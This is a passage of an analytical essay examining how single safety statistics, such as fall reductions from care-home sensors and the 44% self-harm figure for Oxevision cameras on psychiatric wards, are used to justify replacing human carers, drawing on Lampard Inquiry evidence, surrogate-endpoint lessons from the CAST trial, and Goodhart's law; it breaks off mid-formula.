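# When One Safety Statistic Is Used to Justify Replacing Human Care with AI

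## The argument from a single safety number

Care-giving AI is any device or program that does part of a human carer's work, whether watching, reminding, keeping company, soothing or physically assisting. Care homes, hospitals and families use it with people who depend on others, mostly the old, the ill and the very young. Makers and buyers often defend it with a safety metric, a count or rate of one harm such as falls, self-harm incidents or unsafe chatbot replies. The single-number argument is that the AI may take over human care because a safety metric has improved.

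A hypothetical care home shows how the argument works. The home has sixty residents, and at night staff open every bedroom door once an hour to check that the resident is safe. The manager fits each bedroom with a sensor that alerts the night desk to unusual movement or a call for help. For a year the hourly checks continue alongside the sensors, and night-time injuries fall 40% from the previous year. The manager then stops the checks and, because they took up much of the shift, removes one carer from the night roster. When a resident's daughter asks why nobody looks in on her mother any more, the manager cites the 40% fall in injuries.

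That answer justifies the decision only if four things are true:

1. The system lowered the named harm.
2. It did so against the care people would otherwise get.
3. Nothing of comparable importance got worse.
4. The gain survives when the home withdraws human care.

If all four claims are true, it is hard to see what would be wrong with letting the machine replace the carer. But the 40% drop in injuries is direct evidence only for the first claim, and it does not prove even that one. A new night manager, a winter without flu, or the departure of two residents who fell often could each reduce injuries by as much.

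Discussing the other premises requires a few terms. Comparison care is the care, good, poor or absent, against which people judge the machine's results. Here it is the hourly round as one group of staff carried it out in one year, and the same sensor would have looked better in a home with worse nights. Addition means using the machine alongside unchanged human care, while replacement means withdrawing hours of human care because the machine is there. The manager measured an addition and then carried out a replacement, so the year's figures don't cover nights with one carer fewer. Displaced care is the human hours and contacts that stop once the machine is in use, in this case the opening of the door and any exchange between the carer and a resident who was awake. A proxy is a measured quantity that stands in for the outcome people care about. Here injuries stand in for safety and safety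 stands in for being well looked after, and either step can go wrong.

### Forty per cent of what?

Real homes have gone through nearly the same steps. Drovers House, an English care home, began a trial of acoustic monitoring in April 2016, saw night-time falls drop over twelve months, and therefore ended its hourly bedroom visits, according to the trade-press article *Care home residents get lullabies, better sleep and fall down less*. Every resident and family had to consent first. The inference has since become something like sector advice. Care England's *Modernising Night-Time Care* presents a report that the association of care providers wrote with a vendor, according to which hourly checks "can be replaced with continuous, needs-led monitoring". The report's headline figure is a 74.5% reduction in falls, of which 64.5 points are true falls and 9 are incidents that someone mistook for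 a fall and that led to an emergency call. These parts add up to 73.5, and the second does not count falls.

Local pilots have produced similar figures. Surrey and Sussex ICB's *Falls prevention and detection technology cuts hospital admissions in half* reports that four care providers in Surrey recorded 57% fewer falls. Six homes in Dorset recorded 49.2% fewer, though BCP Council quotes a councillor as saying that five of the six saw positive outcomes, so presumably one did not. The largest scheme put about 800 AI-powered lights into 79 homes in the north-west of England. Lancaster University's *Lancashire and South Cumbria Care home falls cut by a third* reports that university researchers evaluated it independently and found a 32% reduction. Both the Surrey and the Lancashire schemes chose homes that stood to gain most. This is a sensible way to spend money, but it is a poor way to estimate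 the technology's effect, because a home chosen after a bad year will usually have a better one next even if it installs nothing.

All these percentages are relative reductions, which don't show how common the harm was to begin with. Suppose that 15 of the invented home's 60 residents had a night-time injury in the year before the sensors and 9 in the year after. The risk fell from 25% to 15%, an absolute reduction of 10 percentage points and a relative reduction of 40% (10 divided by 25). One resident in ten therefore avoids an injury each year. If instead 5 residents had an injury before and 3 after, the relative reduction would still be 40%, but the absolute reduction would be 3.3 points, or one resident in thirty. That is a difference of two people, which could easily be due to chance.

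The difference matters most for the premise that nothing of comparable importance got worse. Six residents benefit in the first case and two in the second, while all sixty lose the hourly visit, if that is a loss. The 40% figure alone is not enough to weigh the benefit against the loss. NHS England describes a pilot in three homes with 90 beds in which night-time falls dropped 55% compared with the previous nine months, but it gives no counts. Falls could have dropped from 40 to 18, or from 200 to 90. The pilot also ran from September 2019 to June 2020, so its last months overlapped with the first wave of Covid-19, when conditions in care homes and patterns of hospital admission were far from normal.

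### Four kinds of machine

Monitors detect signs of trouble and alert a person. They include cameras, microphones, radar, pressure mats and Oxevision, a camera system used on psychiatric wards that has its own 44% statistic. Companions talk to people, remind them of things and keep them company through a screen, a speaker or a robotic cat. One example is ElliQ, a talking tabletop device for older people, whose best-known statistic is about loneliness. Children's devices are toys, robots and apps that talk with children, soothe them or keep them occupied while adults do something else. Physical assistants help the body directly. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) lists robotic arms, smart wheelchairs and exoskeletons among them, with uses from eating to rehabilitation.

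Two Cardiff University researchers write in Robohub's *Could robots help tackle loneliness?* (2026) that the technology is best at monitoring and prompting, but that the companions now on trial cannot help someone up after a fall, wash them or dress them. Most humanoid robots run for between 90 minutes and five hours on a charge. The article also describes a pilot with the charity Age UK South Gloucestershire, in which AI personas talk with older people who live alone and volunteers help those people learn the app. The organisers intend the pilot to supplement the waiting list for human befrienders, not to replace the befrienders.

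### What carers do besides preventing harm

A safety metric measures whether harm was avoided, but much of a carer's work has other aims. The political theorist Joan Tronto and Berenice Fisher divided care into four phases, and *The Deeply Political Act of Caring* (Tronto, 2016) ties each to a moral quality. "Caring about" is noticing that someone has a need, and it takes attentiveness. "Caring for", which Tronto earlier called "taking care of", is accepting responsibility for meeting that need. "Care-giving" is the work itself and takes competence. "Care-receiving" is the response of the person cared for, and it obliges the carer to find out whether the need has gone away, which often reveals a new one. Tronto gives the example of a child who has fallen off his bike, whose skinned knee raises concerns about germs and scrapes, but also about whether he feels safe in the world.

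The phases might occur on a night round when a carer opens a door at three in the morning and sees that a resident is awake and has been crying. She takes responsibility for it, though no procedure mentions it. She sits down, learns that it is the anniversary of a death, and makes tea. At half past three she looks in again to see whether it helped, but the injury count is the same as if she had closed the door.

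A bedroom sensor does part of the first phase. It can detect the events its makers trained it to detect, and somebody else has to do the rest. *Creating Caring Institutions* (Tronto, 2010) lists taking needs as given among the warning signs of bad institutional care, because people disagree about what they need and only find out by talking. A monitor with a fixed list of alarms has that assumption built in. Its defenders can fairly reply that the device in the 90-bed pilot compared each resident's sounds with what was normal for that resident and linked the alert to the care plan, which is more individual than a glance round a door.

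Not every check contains all four phases. According to Care England, staff in six homes made nearly 94,000 checks in three months under the old routine, which took over 8,000 hours, or about five minutes a check. In that time, staff can notice that somebody is unhappy but can rarely do much about it. Tronto's phases describe what an hourly visit can include, but a home that counts only injuries will not find out how often visits include it.

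### Why institutions reach for one number

Care staff are scarce. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, counts an average of 5 long-term care workers for every 100 people aged 65 and over across 31 countries with data. That average did not change between 2013 and 2023, and individual countries range from 13.0 in Norway to 0.2 in Greece. In the overview to a 2023 OECD study, Boulhol and De Tavernier report that a quarter of older Europeans with severe limitations in daily life get neither formal nor family care. They calculate that to meet demand, care's share of all jobs would have to rise by 32% over a decade, or by 27% if each worker became steadily more productive. WHO's *Health workforce strategy & global governance processes* projects a shortage of 11 million health workers by 2030, up from an earlier projection of 10 million, but that figure covers health workers in general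 and is weak evidence about night staffing in care homes.

The shortage of carers depends partly on pay. Personal care workers in the OECD earn around 70% of the average hourly wage, and Boulhol and De Tavernier point out that a staff shortage is always a shortage at current pay and conditions. There is some evidence for this in England. Vacancies in adult social care have fallen to their lowest level in a decade (Eichler, 2026, *Social care vacancies fall to lowest level in a decade*), although growth in filled posts has slowed to 1.4% a year. Turnover among care workers falls from 34.3% to 15.3% where employers combine competitive pay with guaranteed hours, training, qualifications and full-time work. These employers probably differ in other ways too, so the package may not explain the whole gap. Still, when a manager says that no carer is available, it may mean that none is available at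 the pay and conditions offered.

Better terms cost money, and public spending on care is already expected to rise. *Future long-term care expenditure trajectories across OECD countries* (Blavet, Lorenzoni and Rapp, 2026) projects that public spending on long-term care will almost double by 2050, to 2.8% of GDP. A device that could reduce both injuries and staff hours would address concerns about safety and cost. Falls also cost the health service money in ways that loneliness at night does not, or at least not visibly. Care England, for example, cites one home that avoided 44 paramedic callouts in three months.

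Procurement also encourages the use of such numbers. A public buyer generally has to compare offers on criteria set in advance and defend the choice to auditors afterwards, and homes and ambulance services already log falls, callouts and admissions. Figures from one project are also used to promote others. When South West London ICB, an NHS body that plans local services, promoted its own project with AI in care homes, it cited "a similar pilot" with night-time falls more than halved, 75% fewer unnecessary checks and staff time worth about £13,000 per worker. Those are the figures of the 90-bed pilot, so a before-and-after comparison in three homes was being used to support adopting the technology elsewhere.

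Regulators assess devices largely by hazard. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues see rules and standards converging on risk-based governance, and they cite the EU's AI Act, which requires transparency, human oversight and monitoring after sale for higher-risk systems. An assessor taking this approach asks what harm the device could do and whether the maker has that risk under control. The assessment can easily leave out a carer's absence from the corridor, because that absence is not a fault in the device. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also observe that staff may value automation for the time it saves while families put human contact first, a conflict that hazard analysis cannot resolve.

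### The pull of the argument and its weak points

Much of the argument's appeal is deserved, because hourly checks have real drawbacks. A study of three nursing homes and one residential home found that staff entering bedrooms at night can contribute to significantly poorer sleep, and the researchers suggested sensors as a remedy (Medical Xpress, 2013). Checks also leave gaps. A resident who falls just after a check may lie on the floor for most of an hour, and if falls come at random, the average wait is half an hour. In one of the pilot homes, in Malvern, an alert brought night staff to a resident in distress who had had a cardiac arrest. An ambulance came and the resident made a full recovery. Someone who opposes such a device to protect relationships that nobody has measured can seem to put sentiment ahead of preventing other people's broken hips.

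But the Malvern result supports ending the hourly checks far better than it supports replacing carers. The sensors could only raise alerts, and they worked because a full night staff was there to hear them, judge them and call for help. With fewer staff, each alert has fewer people to answer it, and if two come at once, there may be nobody for the second. Boulhol and De Tavernier likewise expect technology to supplement care workers without entirely replacing them in the core tasks.

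NHS England describes the £13,000 as time freed "for other care planning and support activities". If a home uses the time that way, residents lose a brief check at night but may gain an hour of someone's company during the day. The home could just as easily treat the £13,000 as a saving on wages. The reported reduction in falls would be 55% either way, so it does not show which choice the home made.

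## Camera monitoring on psychiatric wards and the 44% figure

Staff on psychiatric wards check on each patient at set intervals, day and night, and if they think a patient is in serious danger, one of them stays with that person the whole time. These checks, called observations, have the same drawbacks as a care home's hourly round, and patients can harm themselves between checks. Oxehealth sells hospitals a bedroom camera system called Oxevision as an aid to observation. Its best-known result is a 44% reduction in self-harm in bedrooms. The company now trades as LIO, but the Lampard Inquiry's *21 July 2026 Transcript* (2026) uses the older names, as does most of the research.

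Much of the public evidence about the system comes from the Lampard Inquiry (2026), a public inquiry into deaths among mental health patients in Essex. The inquiry asked two Oxford statisticians, Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou, to appraise 45 papers on Oxevision and related technology, and heard from them in July 2026.

### What the camera measures and what staff see

The camera works in infrared, so it needs no light in the room. Blood absorbs light, and each heartbeat sends a little more blood through the skin, so the skin's brightness flickers very slightly in time with the pulse. Software measures the pulse rate from this flicker and the breathing rate from small, regular movements of the body. It also tracks where the patient is in the room and flags activity that may mean trouble. Staff get the readings and alerts on a screen in the nursing office or on a portable device.

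Donnelly and Christodoulou told the Lampard Inquiry that the readings can be comparable to those staff take on the ward, but only if the patient keeps still and the camera can see several patches of bare skin. Tattoos can interfere, and the researchers had validated the camera only for a certain range of skin tones. Even if the pulse readings were perfectly accurate, separate studies would be needed to show that patients come to less harm.

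The system also makes recordings. NSUN, a mental health advocacy group, says the company first conceded this at a hearing in October 2025. According to the Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence*, staff at East London NHS Foundation Trust can request the recordings when they review an incident.

Half of England's mental health trusts, the public bodies that run these wards, have used Oxevision, according to Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*. Their reasons vary. Oxford Health, which installed the system in six rooms in 2017, hoped it would help patients sleep, give them more privacy and shorten their stay. *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives* (Griffiths, Saunders and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual justifications for ward surveillance in general, including less violence, less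 self-harm and lower staffing costs. One of the studies it reviewed, by Barrera and colleagues (2020), examined whether nurses could safely carry out observations from the nursing office. So the idea of watching patients without going to see them arose early, although trusts' written procedures generally state that the camera does not replace ordinary observations.

### How 22% became 44%

The 44% comes from Ndebele and colleagues (2024), who studied one female and one male ward at Coventry and Warwickshire Partnership NHS Trust. They used the trust's routine incident reports to calculate the rate of bedroom self-harm before and after the cameras went in, and did the same for control wards without cameras. Oxehealth employees took part in the study.

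Self-harm fell by 22% on the camera wards, but the fall was not statistically significant, meaning that a change of this size would not be very surprising if the cameras had no effect. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, included an increase. Self-harm rose on the control wards. Ndebele and colleagues divided the change on the camera wards by the change on the control wards to get a 44% relative reduction, which was statistically significant. The relative reduction in bedroom incidents involving ligatures was 48%, also statistically significant.

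The size of the rise on the control wards follows from the two percentages. A 22% fall leaves 0.78 of the earlier rate. A 44% relative reduction means that the camera wards' ratio was 0.56 times the control wards' ratio. If the control wards' ratio is *x*, then

0.78 / *x* = 0.56, so *x* = 0.78 / 0.56 ≈ 1.39.

Self-harm on the control wards therefore rose by about 39%, or by anything from 37% to 41% if one allows for rounding. The effect is easier to see with an invented starting point of 100 incidents in each group:

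| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera wards | 100 | 78 | −22% |
| Control wards | 100 | 139 | +39% |

If the camera wards had followed the same trend as the control wards, they would have had 139 incidents. They had 78, which is 61 fewer, or 44%. But incidents on the camera wards fell by only 22. The other 39 come from the rise in incidents on the control wards, where nobody had installed anything.

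Nobody has explained the rise. Donnelly told the Lampard Inquiry that it might have come from a chance mix of patients or some outside factor, and that in such a small study it was "doing a lot of the lifting" to get to 44%. Chance is a serious possibility because self-harm is spread very unevenly among patients. Suppose one patient on a control ward harms herself three times a week for thirteen weeks. She alone adds 39 incidents, the entire rise in the table. If the hospital had happened to put her on a camera ward instead, that group would have gone from 100 incidents to 117 while the control group stayed at 100, and the cameras would have seemed to make self-harm worse.

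A statistically significant result does little to rule this out. Judging whether a gap between two groups of wards is unusual requires knowing how far such wards drift apart without any intervention, and a handful of wards can't provide a good estimate of that. Recording more incidents on the same wards wouldn't help much. A study needs more wards, so that difficult admissions on different wards tend to cancel out.

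The trust also did not choose the camera wards at random. Ndebele and colleagues said they matched the control wards on types of patient, ward size and ways of working. Matching helps, but matched wards can still differ in their managers, their vacancies or the reason somebody wanted cameras there.

In an editorial on the study, Chua and colleagues objected that comparing a fall on one ward with a rise on another exaggerates the apparent effect. Christodoulou thought that was fair. But the 22% fall on the camera wards isn't necessarily a better estimate than the 44% figure, because it assumes that self-harm there would otherwise have stayed the same. If the trust had begun to admit more severely ill patients, self-harm would have been rising everywhere, and a 22% fall against that trend would be more impressive than it looks. Control wards are used to reveal such trends. Donnelly made the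 same point, saying that with many wards in each group and a consistent rise among the controls, the comparison would strengthen the case for the cameras.

The controls were an improvement on earlier studies, but there were too few of them. A manager quoting the result honestly would have to say that self-harm fell by 22% on two wards, possibly by chance, while it rose by about 39% on some similar wards for unknown reasons.

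### The rest of the safety evidence

An earlier study by Ndebele and colleagues (2022) covered 31 patients on one male psychiatric intensive care unit, a small ward for people in acute crisis. It compared the twelve months before and after cameras were installed in 12 bedrooms. Assaults fell, as did the use of rapid tranquillisation after assaults, but the fall in assaults inside bedrooms, where the cameras were, was not statistically significant. The study had no controls, and two of its authors worked for Oxehealth. Donnelly and Christodoulou considered it a reasonable first step but weak evidence.

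Wright and Singh, at the same trust, studied night-time falls on two dementia wards and found fewer falls, fewer moderately severe falls and fewer trips to A&E. They compared a 12-month baseline with the 22 months after installation, again without controls, so the study has the same weakness as the care-home pilots that reported halved falls. Hours of enhanced observation, meaning closer watching than usual, also dropped by 71%, but Wright and Singh did not analyse this further because the trust had changed its observation policy during the study. Had they not known about the change, they would presumably have attributed the drop to the cameras.

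Pooling small studies can sometimes compensate for their size. Kekic and colleagues combined incident data from six trusts on self-harm, falls, assaults, physical restraint and rapid tranquillisation. They reported a "promising association" with fewer incidents and called for studies with stronger controls. Christodoulou told the Lampard Inquiry that their method assumes the system has the same underlying effect everywhere and that results differ only through random error. Kekic and colleagues did not formally test that assumption, which is a strong one for wards as different as these. Pooling also would not remove a flaw shared by all the studies, such as installing the cameras after a bad year.

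How much the pooled data show is disputed. Stop Oxevision, a campaign of people with experience of psychiatric wards, links to a critique on its page *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026). According to the critique, a meta-analysis found no statistically significant association between the monitoring and four of five safety measures, presumably Kekic's five.

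A journal published the original version of the paper in 2023 and later retracted it because some of the authors worked for Oxehealth and had not said so in the conflicts of interest section. They had listed Oxehealth in their affiliations, but the journal hides affiliations from its reviewers, so the reviewers never learned of the connection. Kekic disagreed with the retraction on behalf of all the authors, who published an extended version in 2026. The retraction was about disclosure and does not show that any number was wrong, though reviewers might have asked harder questions about the numbers if they had known who employed the authors.

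Independent reviewers have been less optimistic than the company's collaborators. Griffiths and colleagues found 32 studies of surveillance technology on psychiatric wards, nine of them on camera systems of this type. They rated half of the 32 as low quality and judged that there was too little evidence that the technologies were making wards safer or cheaper. They did not pool the results because the studies measured different outcomes in different populations over different periods. Their review excluded dementia wards, so its conclusions don't apply to the findings about falls. A rapid review by the consultancy SQW for the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care in England, also found limited evidence, much of it from organisations that either had an interest in the technology or were campaigning against it.

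About a third of the papers that Donnelly and Christodoulou appraised had a live conflict of interest. They found no systematic difference between the results of those papers and the others, but they had too few comparable studies to detect one.

### Where the savings come from

Hospitals also buy Oxevision to save staff time, but the figures for those savings are even less certain. In models that Oxehealth paid their institute to build, the health economists Malcolm and colleagues compared the cost of standard care with and without the cameras. Such models estimate savings by multiplying assumed changes in incidents and staff hours by the cost of each, so their results can be no more certain than those assumptions.

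For acute adult wards, the estimated saving depended on an assumed 20% cut in the hours that staff spend on one-to-one observations, in which a member of staff watches a single patient continuously. The confidence interval ran from a 36% fall in hours to a 13% rise, so the data were compatible with the cameras creating more work. When Malcolm and colleagues left one-to-one observations out of the calculation, the system no longer saved money on these wards. They still described it as "likely to be cost saving". Donnelly told the Lampard Inquiry that this phrase had no statistical basis.

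Their second model, for psychiatric intensive care units, drew its clinical data from one before-and-after study that was unpublished at the time. It assumed a 7% cut in one-to-one hours, but the interval around that estimate extended to a 41% rise. The model put the saving at £18 per occupied bed per day, or about £72,000 a year for an average ward. Removing the one-to-one observations, a single uncertain input, cut the yearly saving by more than 98%, to £1,140, or less than 30p per bed per day.

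Even the £72,000 is not guaranteed. The models count reduced hours as cash mainly because a ward can book fewer agency staff, so a ward that uses few of them has little to cut. The result also depends on one-to-one observations at night costing £30 an hour. The models allow for empty beds but not for patients who refuse to have the camera on. A trust that asks for consent could pay for the full system and get only part of the benefit, depending on how the company charges.

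Buckley and colleagues (2024) adapted the earlier modelling with data from five trusts. On 15 July 2026, eight days before Donnelly and Christodoulou gave evidence, the journal retracted their paper for much more serious reasons than those in Kekic's case. According to the retraction notice, the model's data sources were inconsistent, some assumptions lacked justification, and the authors had not had access to the clinical data from all five of the studies behind it. They had also failed to report details of the model or any sensitivity analysis, a test of how much the result changes when the assumptions do. The editors also thought the paper did not deal adequately with the risk of bias from competing interests. All the authors agreed with this retraction. The paper had disclosed that the company shared in the decision to publish, which Christodoulou called unusual, since it might allow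 a company to withhold results it disliked.

Better data would not remove the tension between the saving and the way the cameras are meant to be used. Almost all of the £72,000 is the cost of staff hours no longer given to the patients whom staff consider most at risk. Yet the safety studies tested cameras alongside standard care, and the inquiry has repeatedly heard that Oxevision should not replace one-to-one observations. The saving is compatible with that advice if the cameras make patients safer, so that fewer need constant watching, but the case for that safety effect depends on the evidence described above. Donnelly pointed out that fewer observations might help patients sleep, or might leave them feeling that nobody was looking after them. The economic models do not account for either effect.

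### Could anyone run a proper trial?

The statisticians concluded that the research gives "limited and cautious support" to using the system on psychiatric wards. They saw low to moderate support for the idea that it may improve some safety outcomes, and substantial doubt about the size of the effect, whether the cameras cause it and whether it would appear elsewhere. They knew of no randomised trial of Oxevision on such wards, but both thought researchers could run one by randomising patients, rooms or whole wards. Buckley and colleagues had themselves recommended a trial that randomised groups such as wards.

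Fiona Scolding, the barrister for Oxehealth, put the company's side at the Lampard Inquiry. She suggested that clinicians often rely on observational studies, that companies often pay for research on their own products, and that large studies are hard to arrange on psychiatric wards because they have fewer beds than general hospitals. She also asked whether it would be ethical to randomise patients if doctors already knew that a treatment was useful, because the control group would go without it.

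Donnelly and Christodoulou accepted much of this. They said that observational studies are common and valuable, and that company-funded research is too, though it usually has safeguards such as an analyst who does not know which group is which. They were less persuaded by the ethical objection, which has force only if there is already compelling evidence of benefit. Trials are for cases where that evidence is missing. The shortage of beds is a real obstacle for any single trust, but a smaller one for a system that half the mental health trusts in England have used.

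A trial need not deny anyone the cameras permanently, either. Donnelly described a design in which one group gets the intervention soon and the other gets it later. Several trusts have in effect done this without randomising the order. North East London NHS Foundation Trust, for instance, fitted cameras in the bedrooms of three wards in March 2023, two more in October 2023 and another eight in the first half of 2024. If it had chosen the order at random and collected the same data on every ward throughout, it would have had a far stronger comparison than any that exists now, for little more than the cost of installation. Patients and staff would still have known which wards had cameras, and thirteen wards may be too few to settle the matter.

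### The same cameras, judged differently

North East London's experience also shows how much a safety assessment's findings depend on what the assessor sets out to assess. The trust began with a pilot in a seclusion suite, where staff isolate a patient whose behaviour endangers other people. It then prepared a safety case, a structured argument that a system's hazards are under control. The safety case covered the risks that the software might display the wrong data, that staff might fail to act when a patient's location or activity posed a risk, and that somebody might tamper with the sensor. It rated all the risks as acceptable, found "no high-level risks" and recommended going ahead. The Lampard Inquiry's summary dates the start of the pilot to June 2021 and the safety case to 4 June, so unless one of the dates is wrong, the trust had at most a few days' experience of the system by then.

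In August 2021 the trust ordered the system for all the inpatient wards at Goodmayes Hospital, as well as for its seclusion rooms and section 136 suites, where police bring people for a mental health assessment. This was a much wider use than in one seclusion suite. A camera may be the only way to get a reading from a patient in seclusion, who may be too dangerous to approach, but a nurse can go to the door of an ordinary bedroom to check on a sleeping patient.

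Four years later the trust considered renewing the contract and asked its Relational Care Faculty to review the system. The reviewers found too little evidence that the cameras achieved their purpose. They doubted that patients' consent had been fully informed and free from coercion. They thought concerns about harm to therapeutic and personal care were legitimate, and they raised significant concerns about safety. In July 2025 they recommended removing the system from all bedrooms immediately and from seclusion areas in stages.

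The two documents hardly overlap, so this does not mean the trust discovered that its safety case had been wrong. The trust could control every hazard on the 2021 list and still have a system that patients never properly agreed to and that keeps nurses out of their rooms. Its mistake seems to have been treating an answer about the device's faults as sufficient reason to put it in every bedroom. The first procedure did not require patients' consent, but by October 2023 the cameras were off by default in bedrooms and staff generally needed a patient's agreement to turn them on.

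The trust did not fully follow the review. In January 2026 a further paper recommended keeping the cameras in seclusion rooms and section 136 suites, with tighter governance, and they remain on by default there. East London has the system on 13 wards, but only in their seclusion areas, where it measures pulse and breathing rates and serves as an extra safety net. It does not always seek consent, saying that people in seclusion are often too unwell or distressed to discuss it. South London and Maudsley used the cameras in one seclusion room and a single-patient unit, reported no problems, and stopped when it no longer used those rooms.

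Oxford Health went furthest in the other direction, and by June 2026 it expected to have cameras on 25 of its 26 mental health wards. It expanded the system even though it had twice suspended testing and had complained in its report on the first pilot that the supplier needed to be more open. The trust has required opt-in consent for bedrooms from the start, although clinicians can override the wishes of a patient who lacks the capacity to decide. Feedback from patients and staff was generally positive, but the loss of some clinical computer systems limited what the trust could report about outcomes. The expansion is therefore better evidence that people there like the system than that it prevents harm.

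The Lampard Inquiry also heard from two trusts in person. Leicestershire Partnership piloted Oxevision and turned it down because it found the evidence lacking and already had other technology that did some of the same things. Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys kept it for vital signs and alerts at night, though usage reports from 2024 showed staff also using it by day. That trust is now reviewing the system and may drop it. The trusts were using the cameras for different things, so their decisions can't be counted as simply for or against them. The most consistent support is for using them in seclusion rooms, where it is hardest for staff to go in.

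### From the wards to the inquiry

Staff from the Essex trust at the centre of the Lampard Inquiry described how the system worked in practice. Chloe Cawston found it good for monitoring physical health and sleep, but agreed it should not replace checks in person. Beverly Switzer, a healthcare assistant, had used it to carry out level 2 observations, which are regular checks on a patient's safety, and said her only training had come from another assistant. Dawn Low said the noise of the alerts was constant and staff seemed to carry on regardless. If nobody answers an alert, the patient is no safer than if staff had missed a round, and the situation may be worse if the people in charge believe the ward is being watched continuously.

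Jill Archibald, a consultant nurse who gave expert evidence, found that the system works only if one member of staff is assigned to carry the portable device and respond to it. In her experience, this added work and saved no time, but staff did gain some knowledge of what happened in bedrooms when they were not there. This is only one nurse's account, but it fits fairly well with the economic models, whose intervals included an increase in hours.

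The inquiry returned to the subject at a hearing that began on 5 October 2026. The Lampard Inquiry's *October 2026 Hearing* (2026) announced it as an opportunity to consider interim recommendations. Campaigners have told the inquiry that staff relied on the cameras instead of checking on people and that some patients died as a result. This claim is far more serious than anything in the statistical evidence, and incident rates from a few wards can neither confirm nor refute it. EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension* reports that on 20 October lawyers for bereaved families asked for Oxevision to be suspended across England. The company behind Oxevision replied that the system has helped staff respond to safety incidents. Both accounts could be true of different wards, or of the same ward on different nights. Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard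 findings could come within weeks* (2026) reports that the chair, Kate Lampard, has said she will make interim recommendations if she identifies issues that might pose an urgent risk to patients.

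## Why improving one measured outcome can worsen the others

Even if a good trial confirmed that cameras cut self-harm, or that bedroom sensors cut falls, the case for withdrawing staff would still depend on the third premise, that nothing of comparable importance got worse. Fewer injuries would not prove that a home was better overall. Medicine, economics and AI research all have cases in which a measured outcome improved while people ended up worse off.

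### The CAST trial

In the 1980s, doctors knew that patients with extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) puts their risk of cardiac death at almost four times the normal level. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats. The US regulator approved them for severe cases, and eventually more than 200,000 Americans a year took them, although nobody had tested whether suppressing the beats reduced deaths. The beats were a surrogate endpoint, a measurement researchers use in place of the outcome patients care about, usually because that outcome takes longer to observe.

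The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) finally tested this. Its investigators first tried the drugs on each patient. They then randomised only the 1,727 patients (75% of those recruited) whose irregular beats a drug had suppressed, giving some the drug and others a placebo. By the surrogate measure, the treatment had already worked in all of them. Over an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), against 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%), according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). This is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The 95% confidence interval for the relative risk was 1.6 to 4.5, so chance is a poor explanation.

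The investigators stopped that part of the trial. In the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (Journal Watch, 1991). The moricizine part also ended early, after too many patients died of heart problems in their first two weeks on the drug.

Fleming and DeMets describe four ways in which a surrogate can mislead. It may accompany a disease without being part of how the disease does harm. The disease may do harm in several ways, and the treatment may block only the one the surrogate tracks. The treatment may work in a way the surrogate doesn't measure. Or the treatment may have effects unrelated to the disease, which Fleming and DeMets consider the most important possibility. When a care home ends hourly visits because it has installed fall sensors, that is an effect of this last kind, since ending the visits plays no part in how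 the sensors detect falls.

A surrogate can also predict outcomes correctly for one treatment and incorrectly for another. Fleming and DeMets cite an analysis of 50 randomised trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments, which cut cholesterol by 10% on average and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%. But deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall mortality rose by 1%. In a later Scandinavian trial of simvastatin, a newer drug, cholesterol fell by 25% and deaths from all causes fell by 30%.

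### Prentice's conditions

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measurement is a valid surrogate only if a test of whether the treatment affects the measurement is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Prentice turned this into two working conditions. Let λ(*t*) be the rate at which people suffer the true outcome at time *t*, *S* the history of the surrogate up to then, and *x* the treatment:

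λ(*t* | *S*, *x*) = λ(*t* | *S*)

λ(*t* | *S*) ≠ λ(*t*)

The second condition requires the surrogate to predict the outcome, as irregular heartbeats did. The first is much harder to meet. Once we know a person's history on the surrogate, also knowing which treatment they had must not improve our estimate of their risk. The treatment must affect the outcome only through the surrogate. The CAST drugs failed this condition badly. If they had affected the risk of death only through irregular heartbeats, patients taking them would have died less often than patients not taking them.

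Suppose a care home uses injuries as the surrogate, and the true outcome is the onset of depression. Under the first condition, two residents with the same injury record must face the same risk of depression, whether a carer checks on them every hour or an acoustic sensor monitors them. This could be false because losing the carer's visits might raise a resident's risk, while uninterrupted sleep might lower it. The injury count may therefore understate the sensor's value as easily as overstate it.

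A surrogate's validity also depends on which treatments are being compared. Prentice thought blood pressure might be a valid surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing cholesterol drugs. Similarly, the fall rate may be a fair basis for choosing between two makes of sensor but a poor one for choosing between a sensor and a human caregiver.

Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates this good. Statisticians have since argued over the conditions, and Molenberghs et al. (2002) point out that the conditions are hard to verify and match the definition only for yes-or-no outcomes. But any check on a surrogate also needs data on the true outcome, which a home that records only injuries doesn't have.

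The medical comparison is limited because the irregular beats in CAST mattered mainly as a warning of something worse, whereas a broken hip is a serious harm in itself. Fewer injuries are a real benefit, even if we can infer little from them about the rest of a resident's life. The third premise is that no loss elsewhere is big enough to cancel that benefit.

### Paying for what can be counted

The CAST drugs harmed patients even though no one was trying to meet a target. In an institution, people also change their behavior in response to what others measure. The usual name for this is Goodhart's law, which *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives in its common wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

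The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed how a target can do harm even when the measure is accurate and nobody cheats. In their model a worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only one. Their own example is a teacher whose pupils' basic skills show up in test scores while their curiosity does not. Here the measured task can be preventing falls and the unmeasured one keeping residents company. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured performance. If the worker puts some effort into both tasks, the bonus that is best for employer and worker together is

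α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + r·σ₁²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

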